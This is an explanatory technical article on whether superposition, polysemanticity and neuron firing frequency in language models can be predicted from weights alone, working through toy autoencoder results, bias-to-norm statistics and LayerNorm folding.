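# Predicting superposition and sparse activation from a model's weights alone

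## What is to be predicted, and what weights can say about it

Superposition occurs when a neural network layer represents more properties of the input than it has dimensions or units. Activation is sparse when each unit responds to only a small share of inputs. Researchers who study what language models compute mostly measure both by running the model on a large body of text and recording its internal values. A smaller body of work studies them through the weights, the numbers learned in training, without running the model. How well that works depends a good deal on what one is trying to predict.

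### A neuron and the stream it reads

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a score for every token that might come next. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token position has a vector called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Attention layers move information between positions, while multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. A final matrix, called the unembedding or language-model head, turns the vector into token scores.

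Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the output of an MLP layer as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\mathrm{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}}x + b_{\mathrm{in}}) + b_{\mathrm{out}}$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream after a normalisation step that brings it to a standard length, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. Each entry is one MLP neuron, with an input weight vector $w_{\mathrm{in}}$ (a row of $W_{\mathrm{in}}$), a bias $b$, and an output vector $w_{\mathrm{out}}$ (a column of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$). The neuron applies $\sigma$ to its pre-activation, $w_{\mathrm{in}}\cdot x + b$, multiplies $w_{\mathrm{out}}$ by the result and adds the product to the stream.

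If we ignore normalisation, a neuron in a three-dimensional stream might have $w_{\mathrm{in}} = (2, -1, 0)$, $b = -3$ and $w_{\mathrm{out}} = (0, 0, 0.5)$. Its activation function $\sigma$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The input $(2.5, 0, 1)$ gives a pre-activation of 5 − 3 = 2, so the neuron adds $(0, 0, 1)$ to the stream. The input $(1, 1, 1)$ gives 2 − 1 − 3 = −2, so the neuron adds nothing. GPT-2 uses GeLU, a smoothed ReLU that lets small negative values through, but the results would be much the same.

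Many recent models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies $\sigma(w_{\mathrm{gate}}\cdot x)$ by $w_{\mathrm{in}}\cdot x$, usually with no bias. As in ungated MLPs, the input vectors determine when the neuron is active, and the output vector determines what it adds.

### Features, and more of them than there is room for

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in a vector space. If two features with directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ are present at strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$, the vector contains $a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2$. There is no settled definition of which properties qualify as features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They leaned towards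 the third, though they called it slightly circular. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) still describes a precise definition as elusive. This is a serious problem for predicting how many features a layer holds, but matters little for predicting how often a neuron fires.

Superposition has a more precise definition once the features are given. Let $W$ be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. Elhage and colleagues say that the representation exhibits superposition if $W^{T}W$ is not invertible, which must be the case whenever there are more features than dimensions. Superposition causes interference, the unwanted effect of one feature on another because their directions are not orthogonal. Suppose three features point 120 degrees apart in a plane, so that each pair has a cosine of −0.5. When only the first is present, at strength 1, a reading along its direction gives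 1 and readings along the other two give −0.5, which a ReLU removes. When the first two are both present at strength 1, their readings drop to 0.5, which a ReLU cannot correct.

Such collisions are rare when features are rare. If each feature appears independently on 1% of tokens, two given features appear together on one token in 10,000. High-dimensional spaces also help, because the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension. The superposition hypothesis, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states it, therefore says that networks can represent more features than dimensions as long as each feature activates sparsely. Small trained networks with known features behave this way.

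Superposition can occur in two parts of a transformer. The residual stream can store more features computed by earlier layers than it has dimensions, and an MLP layer can compute more features than it has neurons. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) draw this distinction in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They regard superposition among neurons as less well understood, because the nonlinearity adds interference that a dot product between directions does not capture.

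It also makes much more sense to ask what a single MLP neuron responds to than to ask the same of a single coordinate of the residual stream. Rotating the stream and undoing the rotation in every matrix that reads from it gives the same model with entirely different coordinates (normalisation layers complicate this slightly). Nothing similar works inside an MLP layer, because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately.

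A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, and monosemantic if it responds to one. A neuron that fires on knives, forks and spoons is monosemantic, because all three are cutlery. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a polysemantic neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, which no similar category covers.

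The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* argues that polysemanticity and superposition are different, because polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one explanation of it. If a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must serve several features, but neurons can also serve several features when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. For example, a network can compute the product $xy$ as $\frac{1}{4}(x+y)^2 - \frac{1}{4}(x-y)^2$, with some neurons taking $x+y$ as input and others $x-y$. Every one of these neurons responds to both $x$ and $y$, although there are only two features and plenty of neurons.

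### Three quantities that come apart

The quantities to predict are how often neurons fire, whether a neuron has one meaning or several, and how many features a layer holds.

Activation frequency is the share of tokens on which a neuron's pre-activation is above zero. Gurnee and colleagues call this share "activation sparsity" in the GPT-2 paper, so a neuron with high "activation sparsity" fires often. Here, sparsity means a low activation frequency. Feature density is the number of features a layer represents per neuron, or per dimension for the residual stream.

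Consider a neuron that fires on 0.1% of tokens. It may detect one word that makes up a thousandth of all text. It may equally detect fifty unrelated phrases, each of which turns up once in 50,000 tokens. A firing count cannot separate these cases. Nor does knowing the number of meanings per neuron settle the density of the layer, since several neurons may share the work of representing one feature. If each of $N$ neurons responds to $r$ features, and each of $F$ features is spread over $s$ neurons, then counting neuron–feature pairs both ways gives $Nr = Fs$, and the density $F/N$ is $r/s$. Some invented layers of 1,000 neurons, in which phrases never overlap:

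| What the neurons detect | Activation frequency | Features per neuron ($r$) | Neurons per feature ($s$) | Feature density ($r/s$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word each | 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fifty phrases each, no sharing | 0.1% | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Fifty phrases each, five neurons to a phrase | 0.1% | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Fifty phrases each, fifty neurons to a phrase | 0.1% | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| One broad context each, such as French text | 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

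In the layer that uses fifty neurons for each phrase, every neuron is polysemantic, but the layer has no more features than neurons. The layer of context detectors fires a hundred times as often as the layer of word detectors, but the two layers are equally monosemantic.

Gurnee and colleagues found examples in real networks too. Some neurons in Pythia, a family of open models, are active almost only on French text. One neuron in the smallest Pythia model fires on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other unrelated word sequences.

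Bricken and colleagues tried to eliminate polysemanticity by forcing activations to be sparse. They even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition among neurons, but the neurons still had several meanings. A small calculation explains why. Suppose a single on-off neuron faces four equally common and mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training for next-token prediction can therefore favour several meanings per neuron even when activations are as sparse as possible, so a statistic that perfectly predicts rare firing would still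 not show whether a neuron has one meaning or several.

### Why leave the data out

*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) separates activation-based interpretability, which studies how a model responds to inputs, from weight-based interpretability, which inspects the weights directly. A data-free statistic is weight-based and requires no text and no forward pass (a run of the model). The weights still reflect the training data, but the investigator doesn't have to choose a further dataset.

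The choice of dataset can change what a unit seems to mean. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated unit 221 in the last layer of the language model BERT. In questions from Quora, the unit seemed to be about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages it seemed to be about dated events, and in novels about people pulling out documents and business cards. Across four datasets, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit. These units are coordinates of the model's hidden state, not MLP neurons, and random directions produced patterns just as readily, so the result is weak evidence about how many meanings an MLP neuron has. The dataset also mattered for the Pythia neuron with the unrelated word sequences. When Gurnee and colleagues moved from 300 million tokens of text to 10 billion,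 16 of its top 20 examples were fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

Samples also miss rare inputs. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran the OPT models on over 20 million tokens and found that in some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never fired. They could not tell whether those neurons are unable to fire or respond only to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. A neuron that fires on average once per 100 million tokens has about an 82% chance of not firing in a sample of 20 million, if its firings are independent.

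Analysing weights can also take much less computation than analysing activations. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion recorded activation vectors to analyse a single layer of 512 neurons, whereas computing a norm or a cosine takes one pass over the weight matrices. Some data-free methods need more computation than that. The method in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) needs no forward pass, but it runs 50 rounds of optimisation for every weight vector it decomposes.

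### What the weights leave open

A neuron fires when $w_{\mathrm{in}}\cdot x + b$ is positive, and the weights contain everything in that expression except $x$. If the bias is −2 and $w_{\mathrm{in}}\cdot x$ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over ordinary text, the neuron fires on 2.3% of tokens. If a different body of text shifts the mean to 1, the neuron fires on 15.9% of tokens with the same weights. Any prediction of firing frequency from weights therefore assumes something about the inputs.

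The same gap limits what we can infer about meaning. An input vector may line up with two feature directions, but we cannot tell from the weights whether the second feature ever occurs in text.

Some facts follow from the weights and the architecture alone. If normalisation brings every input to length 32 and $w_{\mathrm{in}}$ has length 1, then $w_{\mathrm{in}}\cdot x$ can never exceed 32, so a bias below −32 would prove the neuron dead on all possible text, but a bias of −2 would not. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, report a proof that some units are always on. In a set of photo classifiers, the features entering a certain layer are never negative, and about 110 of the layer's 128 units have no negative weight and no negative bias, so those units are on for every possible photograph. This argument does not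 carry over to a transformer, because its residual stream takes both positive and negative values.

Their benchmark also gives a rough measure of how much the missing inputs matter. The language model GPT-6 Astra had to build, alter or answer questions about small networks, using weight files and at most 50 runs of a network. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani sorted the tasks by what determines the right answer. The model passed all 448 tasks where the weights alone determined it, 256 of 271 where the weights and a stated statistical model did, and 514 of 742 where the answer depended on real data the model never saw. The tasks differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison. Part of the shortfall came from bad assumptions more than from missing information. On 15 of the hardest photograph tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed one and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 14. A good guess about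 the inputs can evidently help a lot, but it still needs to be checked.

Predictions made from weights can be checked against activations in several ways. A firing count is the share of tokens in a sample text on which each neuron is active. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a labelled property, such as "this text is French", from the activations of a few neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, and researchers often take those items as estimates of the features. An ablation switches a neuron off and measures how much the model's performance drops. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated one French neuron in the smallest Pythia model, the model's loss on French text rose by 8%. Although Avrahamy and colleagues' method is data-free, they tested its results against activations from 2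 million tokens.

Most of the candidate predictors that require no data are simple quantities. For a single neuron, they include its bias, the lengths of its input and output vectors, and the cosine between those vectors. Multiplying the neuron's output vector by the unembedding gives a score for every vocabulary token, and the kurtosis of those scores measures how far a few tokens stand out from the rest. For whole matrices, the candidates include the singular values, which give a matrix's strength along each of its principal directions, and the overlaps between token vectors in the language-model head. Virtual weights, the products of the matrices between two components, estimate how strongly one feature acts on another.

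## The weight pattern that superposition leaves in small models with known features

Experiments on very small networks trained on synthetic data are the reason to expect superposition to show up in biases and norms. The experimenter chooses the features in the data, so it is easy to see which ones the network represents and how its weights change as it represents more.

### An autoencoder with labelled features

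Elhage and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then try to reproduce it. The input is a list of $n$ features. Each feature $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ dimensions, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and reads it out again with the same matrix:

$$h = Wx, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

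Column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The hidden vector $h$ resembles a residual stream, and each output reads one feature's direction and has its own bias. Training minimises the squared error $\sum_i I_i (x_i - y_i)^2$, where the importance $I_i$ weights the error on feature $i$.

Without the ReLU, the best such a network can do is keep the $m$ most important features and drop the rest. With the ReLU, it does the same when features are common, but as they become rarer, it starts to store extra features in overlapping directions.

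The smallest case has two equally important features and one hidden dimension. Each feature is active with probability $p = 1 - S$. If the network represents only the first, with $W = (1, 0)$, the best constant output for the second is its mean, $p/2$, and the expected loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$. The two features can also share the dimension by pointing in opposite directions, with $W = (1, -1)$ and no bias. When only one feature is active, its own output is correct, and the ReLU sets the other output, which would be negative, to the correct value of zero. Errors occur only when both are active, and the expected loss is $p^2/3$. Sharing therefore gives a lower loss whenever $p$ is below 4/7, and at $p = 0.05$ it cuts the loss from 0.016 to 0.0008. If errors on the second feature are weighted only a tenth as much, sharing gives a lower loss only when $p$ is below 0.16. Elhage and colleagues trained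 networks on a grid of sparsities and importances and found that the solutions switch abruptly between ignoring the second feature, sharing the dimension, and representing only the second feature.

The same trade-off holds with more features. Storing a feature helps each time it is active, so the benefit grows with $p$, whereas two given features are active together with probability $p^2$. When features are rare enough, the error on inputs with a single active feature matters most. On those inputs, negative overlaps add no error and a slightly negative bias removes the error from small positive overlaps, which is the basic reason to look for negative biases.

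Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved bounds on how much the loss can fall with and without superposition. Their version of the model has no biases, equally important features, and an odd power $t^k$ in place of the ReLU. Without superposition, the network can reduce the loss by at most order $pm$. With superposition, the reduction can reach order $pm^k$ if features are rare and numerous enough. For ten dimensions and a cubic activation, these reductions are $10p$ and $1000p$, up to constant factors. The weight pattern depends on the activation function, and superposition doesn't always need negative biases, because a cube shrinks an overlap of 0.1 to 0.001 without a bias.

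### Dimensions per feature

In the ReLU autoencoder, a feature that the network represents has a column of length close to 1, and one that it ignores has a column of length close to 0. The sum of all squared entries of $W$, written $\|W\|_F^2$, is therefore roughly the number of represented features. Elhage and colleagues divide the number of dimensions by it to get the dimensions per feature:

$$D^* = \frac{m}{\|W\|_F^2}$$

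*Toy Models of Superposition* reports results for networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, trained at many levels of sparsity. As features became rarer, $D^*$, the number of dimensions per represented feature, stayed at 1 for a while and then at 1/2 for a wide range of sparsities, where pairs of features pointed in opposite directions.

An average like this can hide differences between features, so they also defined the dimensionality of a single feature:

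$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\lVert W_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} (W_j \cdot \hat W_i)^2}$$

Here $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. The numerator is large if the network represents feature $i$ at all. The denominator adds up how strongly every feature, including feature $i$ itself, projects onto $\hat W_i$. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2.

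For a regular pentagon of five unit vectors in a plane, $\|W\|_F^2 = 5$ and $D^* = 2/5$. Each vector has two neighbours at 72 degrees and two at 144 degrees, with squared cosines of 0.095 and 0.655. The denominator of $D_i$ is 1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 2.5, so each feature's dimensionality is 1/2.5 = 2/5, the same as $D^*$.

The two measures differ when the arrangement is uneven. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) give an example where "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" are an opposite pair on a third axis. The average $D^*$ is 3/5, but the first three features have a dimensionality of 2/3 and the other two have 1/2. The five dimensionalities add up to 3, the number of dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues found that trained toy networks come close to using up their dimensions in this way, and proved that the features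 must then fall into evenly spread groups that don't interfere with each other.

Both measures can be computed from $W$ alone, but $D^*$ also assumes that the vectors have lengths close to 1. Elhage and colleagues noticed that their trained pentagons did not lie on the unit circle. The networks had learned a slightly negative bias, which cut off interference, and the lengths of the vectors had changed to compensate. This effect becomes very large when the vectors are packed more tightly.

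### Features on a circle

Gurnee and colleagues give a construction in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that shows how large. Suppose that exactly one of $n$ features is present at a time, always at strength 1. Phrases that end at the current token behave roughly like this, since "social security" and "prime factors" can't both end there. Place the $n$ directions evenly around a circle of radius $\|w\|$, so that neighbours are an angle $\theta = 2\pi/n$ apart. When one feature is present, its own output must be 1 and its neighbours' outputs must be 0:

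$$\|w\|^2 + b = 1, \qquad \|w\|^2\cos\theta + b = 0$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$\|w\|^2 = \frac{1}{1-\cos\theta}, \qquad b = -\frac{\cos\theta}{1-\cos\theta}$$

All other features are further away, so their readings are lower still and the ReLU removes them.

| Features $n$ | Norm $\lVert w\rVert$ | Bias $b$ | Bias × norm | $\lVert W\rVert_F^2$ | Dimensionality $D_i$ |
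|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | −0.45 | −0.54 | 7.2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 2.29 | −4.24 | −9.69 | 52 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 4.52 | −19.4 | −87.8 | 409 | 0.1 |

With ten features, the reading is 5.24 for the feature that is present and 4.24 for each of its two neighbours. With unit-norm weights, these would be 1 and 0.81. The larger norm stretches the gap from 0.19 to 1, but it also raises the neighbours' readings, so the bias has to bring them back down to zero. Each doubling of $n$ roughly doubles the norm and quadruples the bias, because the unit-norm gap shrinks with the square of the angle between neighbouring features.

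Gurnee and colleagues use the product of bias and norm as their indicator of superposition, but the formula they give for it, $\cos\theta/(\cos\theta - 1)$, is the bias alone. The product is $-\cos\theta/(1-\cos\theta)^{3/2}$. Both become steadily more negative as $n$ grows, so the error doesn't change their conclusion.

The table also shows that $\|W\|_F^2$ can be a poor count of features. For twenty features it is 409, and $D^*$ is 0.005 when the true number of dimensions per feature is 0.1. The per-feature measure $D_i$ is correct in every row because scaling all the feature vectors by the same factor doesn't change it.

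The construction works only because the features are binary and never occur together. With ten features, one present at strength 0.5 gives 2.62 before the bias of −4.24 is added, so its output is zero, as it is for any strength below 0.81. If two opposite features are present together, they cancel and every output is zero. If two neighbours are present, each has an output of 5.24 instead of 1. Gurnee and colleagues cite this difference between kinds of features to explain why Elhage and colleagues, whose features take continuous values, rarely saw more than five packed into two dimensions.

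A plane also exaggerates the pattern. For features that never occur together, the norm must be at least $1/\sqrt{1-c}$, where $c$ is the cosine between a feature and its closest neighbours, and the bias at that norm is $-c/(1-c)$. By the Welch bound, the largest cosine among 100,000 directions in 512 dimensions is at least 0.044. A packing close to that limit would hold 195 features per dimension but need a norm of only 1.02 and a bias of only −0.05. The twenty features on the circle have a bias of −19.4 with only 10 features per dimension. A more negative bias is therefore a sign of closer neighbours, but ranking layers of different dimensions by bias can put their feature densities in the wrong order.

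Real inputs contain many features at once, so interference adds up. If $k$ binary features of length 1 are active and no cosine exceeds $\mu$ in absolute value, the readout is at most $k\mu$ for an inactive feature and at least $1 - (k-1)\mu$ for an active one. A bias can separate the two as long as $(2k-1)\mu$ is below 1, which allows 11 active features when $\mu$ is 0.044. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) proved much more general results of this kind in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. Ignoring constant factors, the right bias is enough to identify any combination of up to $\sqrt{m}$ active features for the most evenly spread sets of directions. If the active features are chosen at random, it is enough for nearly all combinations of up to $m/\log n$. The biases in these proofs are small, negative and roughly equal across features, as in trained toy networks.

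### How training changes the norms

Superposition depends on how a model is trained as well as on the sparsity and importance of its features. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained the same kind of autoencoder on 1,000 features, some much more frequent than others, with 10 to 100 hidden dimensions. They controlled superposition through weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step. For negative weight decay, they used a rule that pulls each feature vector's length towards 1.

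Liu and colleagues write the features as rows of $W$, so they speak of row norms. These norms clustered near 0 and near 1, which makes it easy to define the fraction of features that the network represents:

$$\phi_{1/2} = \frac{\text{number of features with } \|W_i\| > 1/2}{n}$$

With strong weight decay, $\phi_{1/2}$ was of the order of $m/n$, the value for a network without superposition (5% of the features for 50 dimensions). With negative weight decay and the same data, $\phi_{1/2}$ was close to 1, so the network stored all 1,000 features. One therefore cannot infer the sparsity of the features from $\phi_{1/2}$ without knowing how the network was trained.

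This measure is somewhat circular because negative decay acts directly on the norms that $\phi_{1/2}$ counts. A vector might have length 1 only because the decay rule gave it that length. But Liu and colleagues found that, among networks of the same width, those with stronger superposition had a lower loss, so the extra vectors were useful.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, replaced the threshold of 1/2 with the participation ratio of the norms:

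$$r = \frac{\left(\sum_i \|W_i\|^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \|W_i\|^4}$$

If $k$ features have equal norms and the rest have norm zero, $r$ equals $k$. Unlike $\|W\|_F^2$, $r$ gives the right count for features on a circle of any radius. Guo and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 equally frequent features, with 50 active at a time on average. In narrow networks, the norms formed two clusters, one near zero, and so did the biases. The best bias for an ignored feature is its average value, here 0.005, whereas a represented feature needs a bias that filters out interference. In wide networks, there was a single cluster because the network represented every feature. If $\bar E$ is the average number of active features, the change from two clusters to one happens at a width of the order of $\bar E \log(n/\bar E)$, which is about 265 here, up to a constant factor. Networks on both sides of the change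 were in superposition, with $r$ above $m$. Two clusters therefore show that the network has left some features out, but not whether the remaining ones overlap.

The relationship between a feature's norm and its frequency is less clear. In the strongly superposed networks of Liu and colleagues, the most frequent features tended to have norms above 1 and the rarer ones norms below 1. Guo and colleagues found the opposite among represented features whose frequencies differed only mildly. More frequent features had smaller norms and less negative biases because they had more room and needed less filtering. The difference might be due to the weight-growth rule in Liu and colleagues' experiments or to their more unequal feature frequencies. A long vector is therefore not a reliable sign of a rare feature, even in these very simple networks.

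Correlations between features also make the weights harder to interpret. When two features usually occur together and there is room for only one, Elhage and colleagues found that the network stores their sum. Both features then point the same way with a length of about 0.71. Their squared lengths add up to 1, so $\|W\|_F^2$ counts one feature, while $\phi_{1/2}$ counts two, although the network can no longer tell them apart. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that a ReLU autoencoder with fewer than six dimensions arranged correlated features in a circle set by the main directions of variation in the data. With more dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs. In the circle, much of the overlap between features helps the reconstruction, because an active feature makes its neighbours more likely to be active. A measure that treats every overlap as interference would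 overstate how much this arrangement harms reconstruction.

Adversarial training offers another way to change superposition and see whether the norms change with it. It trains a network on inputs altered slightly to cause the largest possible error. Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to such inputs more than tripled as superposition formed. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions and measured $\|W\|_F^2/m$, the inverse of $D^*$. Adversarial training lowered it at all four sparsity levels. This number also falls when vectors merely get shorter, so Elimadi's count of columns with a norm below 0.01 is more informative. That count was higher in the adversarially trained networks, which means they had dropped more features.

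Elimadi then made 30 of the features strong by multiplying their values by 6, and 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level, including two levels at which ordinary training removed none. This exact match is less surprising than it sounds, because at the highest sparsity an active weak feature has a strength of about 0.19, while the attack can shift the input by a distance of roughly 0.9, enough to erase or fake any weak feature. The experiment still shows that column norms correctly identify the lost features when the experimenter knows which column belongs to which feature.

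### Without the labels

Every measure in these experiments requires a matrix with one column or row for each feature. Most layers of a trained language model have no such matrix. The rows of $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ in an MLP layer correspond to neurons, and a neuron may respond to many features or to only part of one. In a layer with 2,048 neurons, the participation ratio of the row norms cannot exceed 2,048, however many features the layer computes. It would count the neurons with sizeable weights, so a layer of polysemantic neurons could score the same as a layer of monosemantic ones. The language-model head is a partial exception, since each of its rows corresponds to a known token, and Liu and colleagues treated those tokens as the features.

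The toy autoencoder also has its own decoder, made up of $W^T$, the biases and the ReLU, which we can test on as many inputs as we like. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines superposition by two conditions: the feature directions overlap, and a single decoder recovers each feature to within a stated tolerance. In a language model, the later layers do the decoding, and how well they do it depends on which features occur together in text. Overlap alone therefore cannot establish superposition in this sense.

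Weight norms are also less informative in an MLP than in the toy model. The toy model uses the same matrix to write and to read, and its output has to equal its input, so the scale of its weights is fixed. An MLP neuron has separate input and output weights. With a ReLU, halving $w_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $b$ and doubling $w_{\mathrm{out}}$ leaves the network's behaviour unchanged but divides the product of the bias and the input norm by four. The ratio $b/\|w_{\mathrm{in}}\|$ stays the same.

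Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their circle has one reading neuron for every feature, so it describes superposition in the residual stream, not among neurons. They expect the same remedy for interference to work when there are fewer neurons than features, and they found a striking difference in norms and biases between the early and later layers of Pythia. But they call this pattern "suggestive evidence" and accept that something other than superposition could produce it.

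Another of Elhage and colleagues' toy networks shows that the bias pattern can fail for neurons. They added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which turns the hidden dimensions into real neurons. With ten features and five neurons, the neurons went from monosemantic to polysemantic as features became rarer. This was visible in the weights because each input coordinate was a known feature. But when the hidden neurons also had biases, training made them all positive. This kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU changes nothing, so they were on almost all the time even though the features were rare. Elhage and colleagues regard this as a flaw of the task, since copying an input gives the hidden layer no reason to use its nonlinearity. Still, it shows that a negative bias depends on whether the neuron has something to filter out, as well as on how many features share the layer.

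## Bias and input norm: predicting how often a neuron fires

Of the three quantities, activation frequency is the most directly linked to the weights. Predicting it from a neuron's input vector $w$ and bias $b$ requires only an assumption about how $w\cdot x$ varies over ordinary text.

### The firing probability

GPT-2 and Pythia normalise the residual stream with LayerNorm, which shifts and scales each vector so that its entries have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the resulting inputs are roughly Gaussian and isotropic, meaning that they vary around zero equally in every direction. Then $w\cdot x$ has mean 0 and standard deviation $\|w\|$, and the neuron fires with probability

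$$P(w\cdot x + b > 0) = \Phi\left(\frac{b}{\|w\|}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. The inputs that switch the neuron on lie on one side of a flat boundary, and for a negative bias, $-b/\|w\|$ is the distance from the origin to that boundary. With no bias, the boundary passes through the origin and the neuron fires half the time.

Three invented neurons show how the formula treats bias and norm:

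| Neuron | Bias $b$ | Norm $\lVert w\rVert$ | Product $b\lVert w\rVert$ | Ratio $b/\lVert w\rVert$ | Predicted frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 2 | −2 | −0.5 | 31% |
| B | −2 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 2.3% |
| C | −4 | 2 | −8 | −2 | 2.3% |

A and B have the same product, but A should fire 13 times as often as B, while C should fire as often as B despite having a very different product. So the product, which *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* uses to indicate superposition, is a different predictor from the ratio. The toy model of features on a circle gives no reason to prefer the product, because the ratio, like the product, becomes more negative as features crowd together, from −0.4 with five features to −4.3 with twenty.

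### Making neurons comparable

The stored values of $w$ and $b$ are not quite the ones the formula needs. LayerNorm usually ends by multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain $\gamma_i$ and adding a learned bias $\beta_i$, and the same network can divide its weights between the LayerNorm and the MLP in different ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore folded both parameters into the neurons in their GPT-2 study:

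$$w'_i = \gamma_i w_i, \qquad b' = b + w\cdot\beta$$

Using the folded bias instead of the stored one can change the prediction a lot. If a neuron has a stored bias of 0, $w\cdot\beta = -1$ and a folded norm of 1, the predicted firing rate is 50% of tokens with the stored bias and 16% with the folded bias. The gains also change the norm. Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023) reports that the gains in one block of GPT-2-medium are centred on about 0.45, with some close to zero, so the stored norm there includes weights on coordinates that barely affect the neuron.

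LayerNorm also makes the entries of its output sum to zero before the gain and bias, so adding the same number to every entry of $w'$ changes its norm without affecting the neuron's output. Gurnee and colleagues removed this freedom by subtracting each folded input vector's mean from its entries.

ReLU neurons also have a rescaling symmetry. Multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by a positive constant, and dividing its output weights by the same constant, leaves its behaviour and the ratio $b/\|w\|$ unchanged but alters the product $b\|w\|$.

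Weight decay mostly settles the scale. It penalises $\|w\|^2 + \|w_{\mathrm{out}}\|^2$, which is smallest when the two vectors have the same length. At that point,

$$b\,\|w\| = \frac{b}{\|w\|}\times\|w\|\,\|w_{\mathrm{out}}\|$$

and rescaling cannot change either factor on the right. The product then has a definite value, but it mixes how rarely the neuron fires with how strongly it acts when it does. (This ignores decay on the bias itself, and the balance applies to the stored weights, before folding.)

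With GELU, the symmetry is only approximate. GELU multiplies a pre-activation $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, so a neuron with small input weights is nearly linear and one with large input weights is nearly a ReLU. At $z = -1$, GELU outputs −0.16. If we multiply the input weights and bias by 4 and divide the output weights by 4, the same input contributes only as much as an activation of −0.00003 would with the original output weights. The input norm of a GELU neuron therefore partly indicates how sharply it switches on. Scaling the norm and $b$ together still doesn't change how often the neuron fires, because the sign of the pre-activation stays the same.

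### Inputs with a mean and preferred directions

Real inputs are not isotropic. If they have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ over a body of text, the pre-activation has mean $w\cdot\mu + b$ and variance $w^T\Sigma w$. Provided the pre-activation is roughly Gaussian, the firing probability is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu + b}{\sqrt{w^{T}\Sigma w}}\right)$$

The simpler formula is the special case where $\mu$ is zero and $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix. In general, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ come from data, so the full formula is not a data-free statistic.

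Conjecture found that a histogram of residual-stream values in GPT-2-medium looks nearly Gaussian apart from a few extreme outliers. Despite the near-Gaussian shape, these outliers violate the isotropic assumption. In GPT-2-small, they occur in the same coordinates across tokens and layers, so they act as a constant part of the input. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix also follow a power law, so the stream varies far more in some directions than in others.

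A single outlier coordinate can greatly change how often a neuron fires. Suppose the normalised input has 1,024 entries, one of which always equals 16. The squared entries must add up to 1,024, so the other entries have a standard deviation of about 0.87. Take a neuron with norm 1 and bias −1, which the isotropic formula predicts will fire on 16% of tokens. If its weight on the outlier coordinate is −0.1, its mean pre-activation is −2.6 and it fires on 0.13% of tokens, while a weight of +0.1 raises the mean to 0.6 and the firing rate to 76%. That weight accounts for only 1% of the neuron's squared norm, and the outlier would be only about one in a thousand values in a histogram of the input.

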